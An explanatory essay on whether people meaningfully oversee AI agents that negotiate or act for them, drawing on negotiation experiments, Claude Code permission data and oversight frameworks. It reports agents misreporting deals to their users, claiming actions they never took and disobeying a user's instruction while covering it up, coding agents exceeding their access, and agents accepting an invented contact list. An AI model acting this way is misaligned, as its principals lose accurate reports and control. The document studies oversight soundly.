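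The other players' ignorance may also have helped the Delegate. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people in groups of three bargained over how to split 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split, even one that left the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although every player was human. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. They joined slightly fewer agreements, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join.

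The penalty was similar whether the instructions described the AI as independent (£0.160 per round) or as acting for a human (£0.148). In Zhu and colleagues' game, access to the Delegate raised the average player's gain by about 16%. The two games are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but a delegate that has to identify itself might lose much of its advantage. Godazgar and colleagues did not test whether the penalty shrinks when the other side knows that a human will review the deal.

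### Giving one side a user

Pan and colleagues compared two versions of the same negotiation games. In one, both agents received their users' preferences in writing and bargained alone. In the other, one of the agents consulted its user before the first offer and could ask for advice between offers. That agent needed its user's consent to accept a deal, and if the user refused, the agent went back to bargaining. The comparison covered seven games and eight models, with 11,200 runs.

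The users were simulated. In the main experiment, each was a copy of the language model GPT-5.6 Terra with instructions describing the user's goals. The users saw only their conversation with their own agent, not the messages between the two agents, so like many approvers, they depended on the agent's account of the bargaining.

Pan and colleagues also ran versions in which the user did less. An "opening-only" user gave guidance at the start, answered every later question with "I'll leave it to you", and always consented. A passive user did the same but offered no guidance beyond its written preferences.

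| User | Change in the party's own payout | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Opening-only | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Passive | −0.3% (not significant) | 8.6% |

Having a user therefore helped only when the user said something useful, and advice given only at the start helped about half as much as advice given throughout. With an active user, agents generally opened with more ambitious offers and conceded in smaller steps. They made five offers per negotiation on average instead of three.

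The agents also presented a user's soft preference as a fixed limit more often in runs with a user (17%) than in runs without one (3%). One agent called a target "non-negotiable" although its user had described it as a strong target and not a hard minimum. This resembles the commitment tactics that Schelling described, but the tactic was almost unrelated to payouts. It also took a decision away from the user, who had wanted to stay flexible.

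The user's power to refuse seems to have contributed little to the gain. In a follow-up with four of the models, parties with a fully active user gained 24.0%. When Pan and colleagues removed only the consent step, the gain was 22.5%. The users in these games influenced the result mainly by shaping the offers, which fits the theory that a mandate or a right to amend can be worth much more than a veto. Pan and colleagues do not report how often active users refused, so it is unclear how much the veto affected the results.

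A human approver might not produce the same gain. The simulated user read every message, knew exactly what each outcome was worth to it, and was a capable negotiator, so one party effectively had two language models working for it while the other had one. The gain was 19.0% for agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model, but 9.6% when the agent was GPT-5.6 Terra, the same model as the simulated user, and a statistically insignificant 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model's good tactical advice. The purchasing manager knows her production line better than any model, but she may not know that 75 is a better opening offer than 95.

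Pan and colleagues repeated two of the games with other models as the user and still found gains on average, so the result doesn't depend on one simulated user, though it may depend on the user paying perfect attention.

### What the agents told their users

In 14.3% of runs with an active user, the agent misled or pressured the user at least once. The most common problem was misreporting, which occurred in 13.0% of runs. In these cases, the agent's account contradicted what had happened between the agents or left out an important alternative. In 3.3% of runs, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as sending a counteroffer. Rates ranged from 1.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A language model labeled the runs, and its labels agreed well but not perfectly with a researcher's for 20 negotiations, so small differences between models mean little.

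In one published transcript, a consent step exposed an agent's false description of a deal. The parties were dividing three books, two hats and a ball, and the other side offered the user both hats. The agent told its user that the offer also included the ball, and the user told it to accept. When the agent asked for final consent, the software attached the exact terms, which gave the ball to the other side. The agent had noticed its mistake by then, according to its private notes, but it told the user that the system was asking about the wrong deal. The user compared the terms, saw that the ball was missing, and refused.

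In the other transcript, the parties were dividing $100. The user told its agent to offer the other side $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent promised to do so, then accepted $43 without offering $42. It reported that the other side had "held firm at $43". The attached terms were correct this time, so the user had nothing to object to and consented.

The user lost $1 at most, but the same could happen with a much larger sum. Software can show an approver the exact terms without relying on the agent, as AP2's consent screen does. But if the agent also tells her that the supplier refused to go below 120 units, she can't check that claim from the terms, and it may be the main reason she approves.

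In the four-model follow-up, Pan and colleagues let users read the messages between the agents. Agents misled or pressured users about as often with this transcript (13.9% of runs) as without it (13.4%), so they apparently didn't become more careful when users could check their claims. These figures measure what the agents wrote, not what users believed, so the transcript may still have been useful. The gain in payout was 22.2% with the transcript, slightly smaller than without it.

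Removing the consent step had a much larger effect, cutting the rate from 13.4% to 4.3%. An agent that asks for consent has to describe the deal, and it can describe it wrongly. This supports having ordinary software, instead of the agent, write as much of the request as possible. It is a weak reason to abolish consent, because without it the user in the first transcript would have lost the ball and might never have found out.

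The agents also behaved somewhat worse toward the other side when they had a user. They made false statements about the negotiation, invented urgency or offered terms outside the rules in 5.5% of runs, compared with 2.6% without a user. Longer negotiations explain about a third of this increase, and Pan and colleagues can't say what explains the rest. No misconduct toward either side had a measurable connection with higher payouts, so it looks more like unreliability than a strategy that works.

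### One party's payout and the group's total

Pan and colleagues found that an active user helps, whereas Zhu and colleagues concluded that human intervention is a hindrance. The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues measured what the party with the user earned, while the gain that Zhu and colleagues found was in the total for all three players. Zhu and colleagues also report a gain for individuals, but since everyone in a group had access to the same assistance, that figure is the group's gain divided by three. It can't show whether one player did well at another's expense.

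In the purchasing example, the two measures can give opposite results. Suppose the agents are about to settle on 100 units, which is worth $400 to the manager's firm and $200 to the supplier. A sales director at the supplier then tells its agent to hold out for 120, and the manager's agent gives in. The supplier gains $100 and the manager's firm loses $200, so the joint surplus falls by $100. A study of the supplier's payout would find that adding a human helped, while a study of the joint surplus would find that it did harm.

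Five of the seven games that Pan and colleagues used can only show a gain of the first kind, because the parties divide a fixed amount whenever they reach a deal. For instance, an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 90 to the buyer, so every price between those figures splits the same 50. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, unless the user prevents the talks from breaking down. Having a user significantly raised the payout in these five games only.

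In the other two games, the parties value the items differently, so a trade can benefit both. These are the game about campers sharing food, water and firewood, and the one with the books, hats and balls. The user made no significant difference in either game. The chip game also allows trades that benefit both sides, and access to the Advisor made almost no difference to what players earned in it. In all three games, then, a human, real or simulated, who could steer the bargaining neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt. Letting the AI act alone might still do better, as the Delegate's result suggests.

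Another difference is that Pan and colleagues gave a user to only one side in their main comparison, while all three players in a chip game had the same assistance. An advantage over an unassisted opponent may disappear when the opponent gets the same help. If the supplier's agent and the manager's agent both had a human urging them to hold out, the firms might agree on a similar order after more rounds, or on no order at all.

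The manager's firm cares about its own $400 and would sensibly accept a smaller joint surplus to get more of it, while a marketplace operator or a regulator has more reason to care about the total. Even in Delegate games, players who never let the Delegate make an offer earned slightly more on average than those who did. A firm could therefore prefer to keep control itself and still want everyone else to delegate.

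### Real people with a veto

None of these experiments gave a real person a veto over a complete deal. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) did, but in an unusual setting where the people had already negotiated a deal themselves. Pairs of participants bargained over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, a language model then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence, and drafted a revised deal. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted it.

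Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added terms that people had mostly forgotten, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Participants who had received a proposal rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for those who hadn't.

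These are close to ideal conditions for a veto. The fallback was a deal that both sides had already found acceptable, so a bad proposal could do little harm as long as they recognised it as bad. This fallback also made it safer for people to be frank. A buyer who urgently needs the domain has good reason to hide that while the price is open, but once the price is fixed, the seller can't use the buyer's urgency to demand more. The purchasing manager's fallback of 60 units gives her much less protection, and she can't safely reveal that she would accept 140.

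The same idea worked less well when people had to do more. In an earlier system that Yang and Nyarko cite, 163 pairs reached a deal that left possible gains unused. Only 52 of them entered the phase for improving it, and 21 got a better deal. That system required the two sides to negotiate again, whereas the newer one asked each side for a yes or a no. Making approval easy increases the number of improvements that go through, but it could also let through more changes that aren't improvements.

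The evidence that the revised deals were better comes from what participants said about them. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention or from hearing that the new deal would benefit both sides. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this and suggest using games in which researchers can calculate what each deal is worth.

People said yes to 139 of 150 proposals, counting the two sides separately. Because the model's proposals were always meant to help, that rate can't show whether people read the new terms carefully or trusted a neutral AI.

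## Do approvers examine what they approve?

When nearly all the proposals are good, a high approval rate, like the 93% in Yang and Nyarko's experiment, doesn't show whether an approver is careful or approves without checking. A careful approver differs by rejecting bad proposals more often than good ones.

Suppose agents bring the purchasing manager 1,000 proposed orders over several years, and 10 of them are bad for her firm, like the order for 170 units. The table compares four ways she could respond to the proposals.

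| How she answers | Bad orders rejected, of 10 | Good orders rejected, of 990 | Approval rate | Gap between the two rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the bad orders | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100 points |
| Checks each order but is overcautious | 9 | 21 | 97% | 88 points |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% | 0 points |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 points |

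The gap in the last column is the test for rubber-stamping. The approval rates of a perfect approver and one who never looks differ by only one percentage point, and two approvers with the same 97% approval rate can have completely different gaps.

The gap is hard to measure at work, because somebody has to find out which orders were bad. Ten bad orders are also a small sample. If the manager rejected three, her true rate of catching bad orders could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. Planting bad proposals in an experiment solves both problems.

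Some studies measure only how often people agree with the AI. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses agreement to measure *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. This measure can't distinguish someone who studies a case and reaches the same conclusion as the AI from someone who never opened the file. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a better measure from an earlier medical review: the number of cases in which a wrong AI output changed a person's correct first judgment. To apply this to the manager, she would have to write down the order she thinks right before seeing the agents' 120, because an approver who first hears of a deal when the request arrives has no first judgment to change.

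### What she needs in order to refuse

An approver can reliably reject bad proposals only if she has the means to recognise them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) sets out conditions for this in its 9A Framework for research shared between people and AI. Under the framework, approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may take the blame for results she couldn't control.

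For the order of 120 units, the manager would need the stock figures, the storage costs and any argument against the order that her agent found. She would also need to be able to request a quote for extra warehouse space and have time to wait for it. A message that reads "120 units, approval recommended" above two buttons gives her neither this information nor the chance to get a quote.

The manager can lack the power to override even when she has a button for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the condition that overriding must not hurt an approver's career under a throughput metric. If the manager's bonus depends on how many orders she completes each week, every rejection costs her money.

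These conditions make a large gap possible but don't guarantee one, because an approver who has all the evidence may still not read it. Zheng and colleagues also caution that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together. A paragraph of reasons from the manager's agent may therefore not improve her decision.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

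The most detailed figures on approval come from programming. By default, Claude Code long asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It also says that most of the commands are probably safe, in which case careful users would approve nearly all of them too.

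Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans, though some probably wanted to amend the plan and had to reject it first. A plan is easier to read than a command, and it contains choices a programmer is likely to have a view on. The final terms of a deal resemble a plan in these respects, whereas confirming each message of a negotiation, as Lio's new customers do, is more like approving commands.

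Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

Anthropic tested whether users would approve a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

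The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

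Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, because the software also caught almost every danger that the testers noticed.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more common among those who had already answered 50 prompts.

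Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands when they were fresh. In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, the catch rate started at 100% and never fell below 20%, whereas these testers started at about 17%. Spacing out the requests would therefore have helped them much less than the simulation suggests.

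The test doesn't show how often the same testers rejected harmless commands. If they did so 3% of the time, like ordinary users, they rejected dangerous commands only about 11 points more often than harmless ones overall, and 2 points more often after 50 prompts, which is very close to a rubber stamp. The difference seems far larger for the automated check. According to Anthropic, an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of the company's own traffic. That version also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the 89% may be somewhat high for less obvious dangers.

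Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, so the difference may partly reflect the work they were doing.

### How far this applies to deals

The testers had little to lose, because they worked in a test environment with code that wasn't theirs. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. A manager whose firm will have to pay for 170 units has a much better reason to read the request.

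She also has an easier text to read, since anyone who knows the factory understands "170 units a month", while a command can be obscure even to a programmer. She probably approves a few orders a day instead of dozens of commands an hour. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a bad deal can look reasonable, like the $38 for the broken bike in Anthropic's market. Approvers may well look at deals more closely than the testers looked at commands and still miss many of the bad ones.

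The automated check would be harder to transfer to negotiations. Deleting a company's database is almost always a bad idea, so a model can learn to block it, but whether 120 units is too many depends on the warehouse. Software can check the order against the manager's mandate, but she only receives the orders that the mandate doesn't settle.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In the same announcement, it advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but an independent replication would be useful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people examine such changes much more carefully than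 the testers examined their prompts, and the experiment didn't measure whether they do.

### When the danger is not in the prompt

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Unlike the testers, the approvers in these cases often didn't have the dangerous text in front of them. Of the reports, 158 described actual harm, such as a wiped drive, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused any known damage.

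The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the prompt didn't contain what the user needed to know. A few reports belong to both groups. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Studying the prompt for longer would not have told the user what that code was. In purchasing, a request to approve "120 units on the attached terms" would have the same problem if the terms commit the firm for three years and the attachment doesn't open.

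Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected because users who face hundreds of uninformative prompts eventually allow everything. Anthropic's figures on permission rules fit this account, although neither source shows that the poor prompts caused the change in behavior.

The reports can't show how common these failures are, because people publish disasters and not the cases where an approval prompt prevented one. It is also uncertain how much damage a prompt would have prevented in the 80 cases without one. If those users had been as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, most would have approved the harmful action anyway. The approver usually wasn't the only weak point, either. The model contributed to the failure in 168 of the 290 reports, and the software that carries out its commands contributed in 218.

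### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A user who stops approving each action may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the main evidence for this. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

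Anthropic concludes that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users give up their veto over single actions, let the agent work, and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's internal results fit this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

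*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of session logs, also shows active users. They interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they objected to what it had done or asked for a correction. The share of prompts followed by objections or correction requests was about the same whether users wrote code alongside the agent or left all the coding to it.

However, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, experienced users grant agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Some increase in interruptions would occur even without closer monitoring, because users who stop approving each action can no longer redirect the agent at the next approval prompt and have more need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In 17% of them the agent was slow,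 stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Neither study reports whether users interrupt harmful turns more often than harmless ones, so it remains unclear here too whether users are rubber-stamping.

Stopping an agent also works better in programming than in a negotiation, because a programmer can usually undo a change. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is much like sending a binding acceptance to a supplier. Even with files, the damage was permanent in 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome.

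The manager could sensibly monitor the bargaining the way experienced programmers monitor their agent, stepping in when the figures drift toward 170. But she can control the acceptance itself only through a mandate or an approval.

### Advice on jobs, loans and debts

Hiring experiments are closer to the manager's position, because the reviewer reads a recommendation in ordinary language and makes a business decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates to interview for 16 occupations. In each of 1,526 scenarios, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. The researchers matched the white and non-white candidates for quality and simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them control how biased those recommendations were.

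Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Under some conditions, the bias also affected people who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

Each choice was defensible on its own, since the candidates were equally good and the recommendation could serve as a tie-breaker. The discrimination was visible only across many choices. A purchasing agent that slightly prefers one supplier could likewise settle nearly all the close decisions in that supplier's favor, and an approver who reviewed deals one at a time would find nothing to object to.

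People can also override an AI often and still not examine its advice any better. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

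Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very much. They chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the applicants were two grades apart. The discriminatory AI still shifted their choices against women and Italians. Their many rejections did not filter out the discrimination, so a low approval rate is no better evidence of examination than a high one.

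Besides inattention, financial incentives are a possible explanation. The discriminatory models predicted performance with 91–92% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones, although the researchers didn't test the models on separate data. Participants' pay depended on picking good performers, so they had no financial reason to prefer the fair AI. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. But they didn't act consistently on the financial motive, since most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI they had.

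Field studies also give mixed results on overriding. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites research on 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made exceptions more often had worse hires on average. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and another in which some judges did better than the algorithm. An override helps when the person knows something the system doesn't, and a count of overrides doesn't show whether that was the case.

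Approvers can also miss many errors when no machine is advising them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against a defendant. Defendants in such cases typically never respond, so the court's own review is their main protection. The audit found that 4% of the judgments should not have been granted, 10% should have been for less money, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before approval. About half of the sample was drawn from requests for judgment, all of which the court had eventually granted.

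A lack of time can evidently produce much the same result as too much trust. The court's attorneys are experts and the stakes are real, but they spend about four minutes on a case and must check some 55 pages against more than a dozen requirements. The auditors' assistants took 14 minutes.

A quick review can still be a good one. Worledge and colleagues gave some of 66 law students an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and highlighted the supporting passage in the file. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. The time an approver spends on a deal is therefore a doubtful measure of how well she examined it, unless we also know how easy the evidence was to find.

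### Inattention, lost skill and justified trust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. The manager makes an error of commission if she approves 170 units because her agent recommends it. She makes an error of omission if the contract renews automatically, the agent doesn't mention it, and she doesn't check. Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent in negotiations, because a summary of the deal gives her no reason to search for what it leaves out.

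The usual explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and the military and attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention. An approver with other work will tend to neglect whatever the machine appears to have covered. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favorable attitude to AI. If approving an order takes one click and rejecting it means reopening the negotiation, the manager will probably approve some orders she would otherwise have refused.

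Approvers may also lose the skill to recognise a bad deal, even when they look carefully. The manager knows her line needs about 100 units because she used to work out the orders herself. After some years of approving an agent's figures, she may no longer know this, and her successor may never have learned it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people with fluent AI help believed they understood the material well but had learned the least.

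Reduced effort can look like lost skill. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but, when given a better one, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. The experienced recruiters presumably still had their expertise but used it less, much as Athey and colleagues predicted with their employee "asleep at the wheel". To show that skill itself fades, researchers would have to follow the same approvers for a long time and test them without the AI.

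Sometimes not checking is the right decision. Suppose again that 1 order in 100 is bad, and that approving a bad one leaves the firm $300 worse off than the fallback. A perfect check then saves $3 per order on average, which pays for very little of the manager's time. If a good order is worth $200, the overcautious manager in the first table would even do worse than one who approved everything. She saves $2,700 by rejecting nine bad orders but loses $4,200 by rejecting 21 good ones. If a bad order cost $3,000 instead, her checks would save $27,000, far more than the $4,200 lost on good orders.

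A manager who trusts her agent for good reasons will still look harder at an unusually large order, a new supplier, or anything the agent sends in the weeks after a mistake, while an inattentive manager will treat these like any other request. Claude Code users are somewhat selective in this way, since they reject far more plans than commands. Anthropic's testers seem more inattentive, since most approved a command whose danger was plain from the text, although the artificial setting partly excuses them.

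Trust is also harder to justify in a negotiation than in most other uses of AI, because it can increase the share of bad proposals. If a supplier's agent detects that the manager approves everything, the supplier has a reason to ask for more. If the share of bad orders rose from 1% to 10%, checking an order would be worth $30 instead of $3, but the manager would discover the change only if she kept checking some orders.

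## One approver for many agents, and several approvers for one deal

A manager with one purchasing agent can keep checking some of its orders. If her firm gives her ten agents, each bargaining with a different supplier, she has to divide her time among their requests and may barely glance at the order for 170 units. The firm can limit how many agents she supervises or add approvers, but neither works as well as you would expect from simple arithmetic.

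### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on robots offers a formula for the limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define a robot's *neglect time* as how long it can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction effort* is, roughly, the time a person then spends on it. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once:

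fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction effort) + 1

Suppose each of the manager's agents bargains for 20 minutes, and she then reviews the result in two minutes. Her fan-out is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11. Each agent takes up two minutes of her time in every 22, so 11 agents keep her fully occupied.

A higher fan-out isn't always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time without being more useful. Similarly, the manager could raise her fan-out to 21 by cutting each review to one minute, even if she then approved everything. Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction effort to grow as people take on more robots, because people have to remember what each one was doing.

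The figure of 11 also assumes that the agents finish at evenly spaced times, but in practice several will sometimes need her at once. The table uses a standard queueing model in which the actual times vary randomly, with averages of 20 minutes and two minutes.

| Agents | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average wait before she starts on a deal | Deals reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 minutes | 20 |
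| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes | 25 |
| 15 | 96% | 9.1 minutes | 29 |

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the manager should stop at eight agents. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* concludes instead that the largest workable team is always at least as big as the fan-out. Both can be right, because with 11 agents she still has some idle minutes. A twelfth would let her get through more deals, but every deal would wait longer and she would have less time to look at anything twice.

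Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. They added it to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help. Including these delays lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software the operators used. The same percentage reduction would lower the manager's 11 agents to between four and seven.

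The smallest reduction came with the most automated software, which fired a drone's weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also couldn't separately measure how long operators took to switch between drones, because they could see when someone selected a drone but not when that person had remembered what it was doing.

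The manager's agents alert her when they need approval, so she should overlook fewer requests than the drone operators did. But an agent that has stalled, or is slowly making concessions within its mandate, sends no request. How long she leaves an agent alone depends on her trust in it as well as its ability. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. If the manager checks each agent every five minutes because she doesn't trust it, she can supervise only three agents.

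Software developers who run several coding agents are in a similar position. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 of them, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. One described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". The researchers then gave 16 developers a dashboard that showed what each agent was doing and which ones needed input. The peak number of agents each developer ran at once rose from an average of 2.3 to 3.3, and they completed 63% more tasks per minute, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A similar dashboard might let the purchasing manager run more negotiations without helping her judge them.

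### Oversight saturation

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the term *oversight saturation* for when agents act too fast and at too large a scale for their human overseers to keep up. They expect saturation to cause the automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill described earlier, and to lead some reviewers to disengage altogether. All of this can happen long before a bad deal causes visible damage. They wrote the framework at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which received it in August 2026.

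Within a single firm, Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum review load for each person. The firm would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeded the maximum, the firm would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In effect, the manager's limit of eight agents would become a rule that software enforces.

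Negotiations between firms are harder to control, because neither firm can inspect the other's agents or undo a commitment by itself. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of bargaining, the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and closes the deal at a price above the new limit. The buyer's only recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process.

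Reid and colleagues propose that agents check their authority again immediately before they commit. Both agents should also send a structured acknowledgement of the terms, using phrases with agreed meanings, such as "place order", so that the two firms can compare what they think they are agreeing to. A cooling-off period would give the principals time to intervene before the deal takes effect. The firms would also keep a shared log for later investigations, in which each signs its own entries and neither can secretly change the other's.

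The acknowledgement seems the most useful of these for a busy approver, because software can compare two sets of terms without her. A cooling-off period helps her less, since she still has to find the bad deal among that day's pending deals. The supplier would also have to accept these arrangements. The framework collects existing research and practice but doesn't test whether the arrangements work.

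### Deals that pass through several agents

So far, a single agent has prepared each order. In a larger firm, one agent might read the stock records, a second forecast demand, a third bargain with the supplier, and a fourth write the request for approval. Suppose the first agent mistakes a one-off order for spare parts for regular demand. The second then forecasts demand of 120 units, the third obtains 120, and the fourth writes that it has secured 120 units in line with the forecast. The summary is accurate, but it gives the manager no sign that the forecast treated a one-off order as regular demand.

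If each of the four agents gets its step right 95% of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, only about 81% (0.95⁴) of the requests will be free of mistakes. The other 19% may look no different.

Agents often accept each other's mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The four agents were based on models from different companies, so mixing models didn't prevent the error from spreading.

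In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter had shut down the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. An AI model did most of this analysis, though a plain text search was enough to find the shutdowns. Because all 95 runs had failed, the study can't show how often agents in a chain catch each other's errors.

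A longer chain isn't necessarily less accurate. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined systems that write research reports and found that agents later in the information flow hallucinated less than earlier ones. The later agents ran on stronger models, which may explain the difference. A strong final agent might therefore correct some earlier errors, but the approver can't tell from a fluent summary whether it did.

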